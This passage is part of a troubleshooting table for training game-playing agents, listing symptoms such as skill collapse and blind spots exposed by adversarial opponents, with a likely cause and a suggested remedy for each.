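| All skills decline together | Collapse | Train a new network on the same data to see whether the old one can no longer learn |
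| The agent passes every test, but only against opponents from its own run | A shared blind spot may remain | Train adversaries with many different settings |
| An adversary that plays badly wins most games | A blind spot that ordinary opponents rarely reach | Repair the agent, retest it against normal opponents, and train a new adversary |
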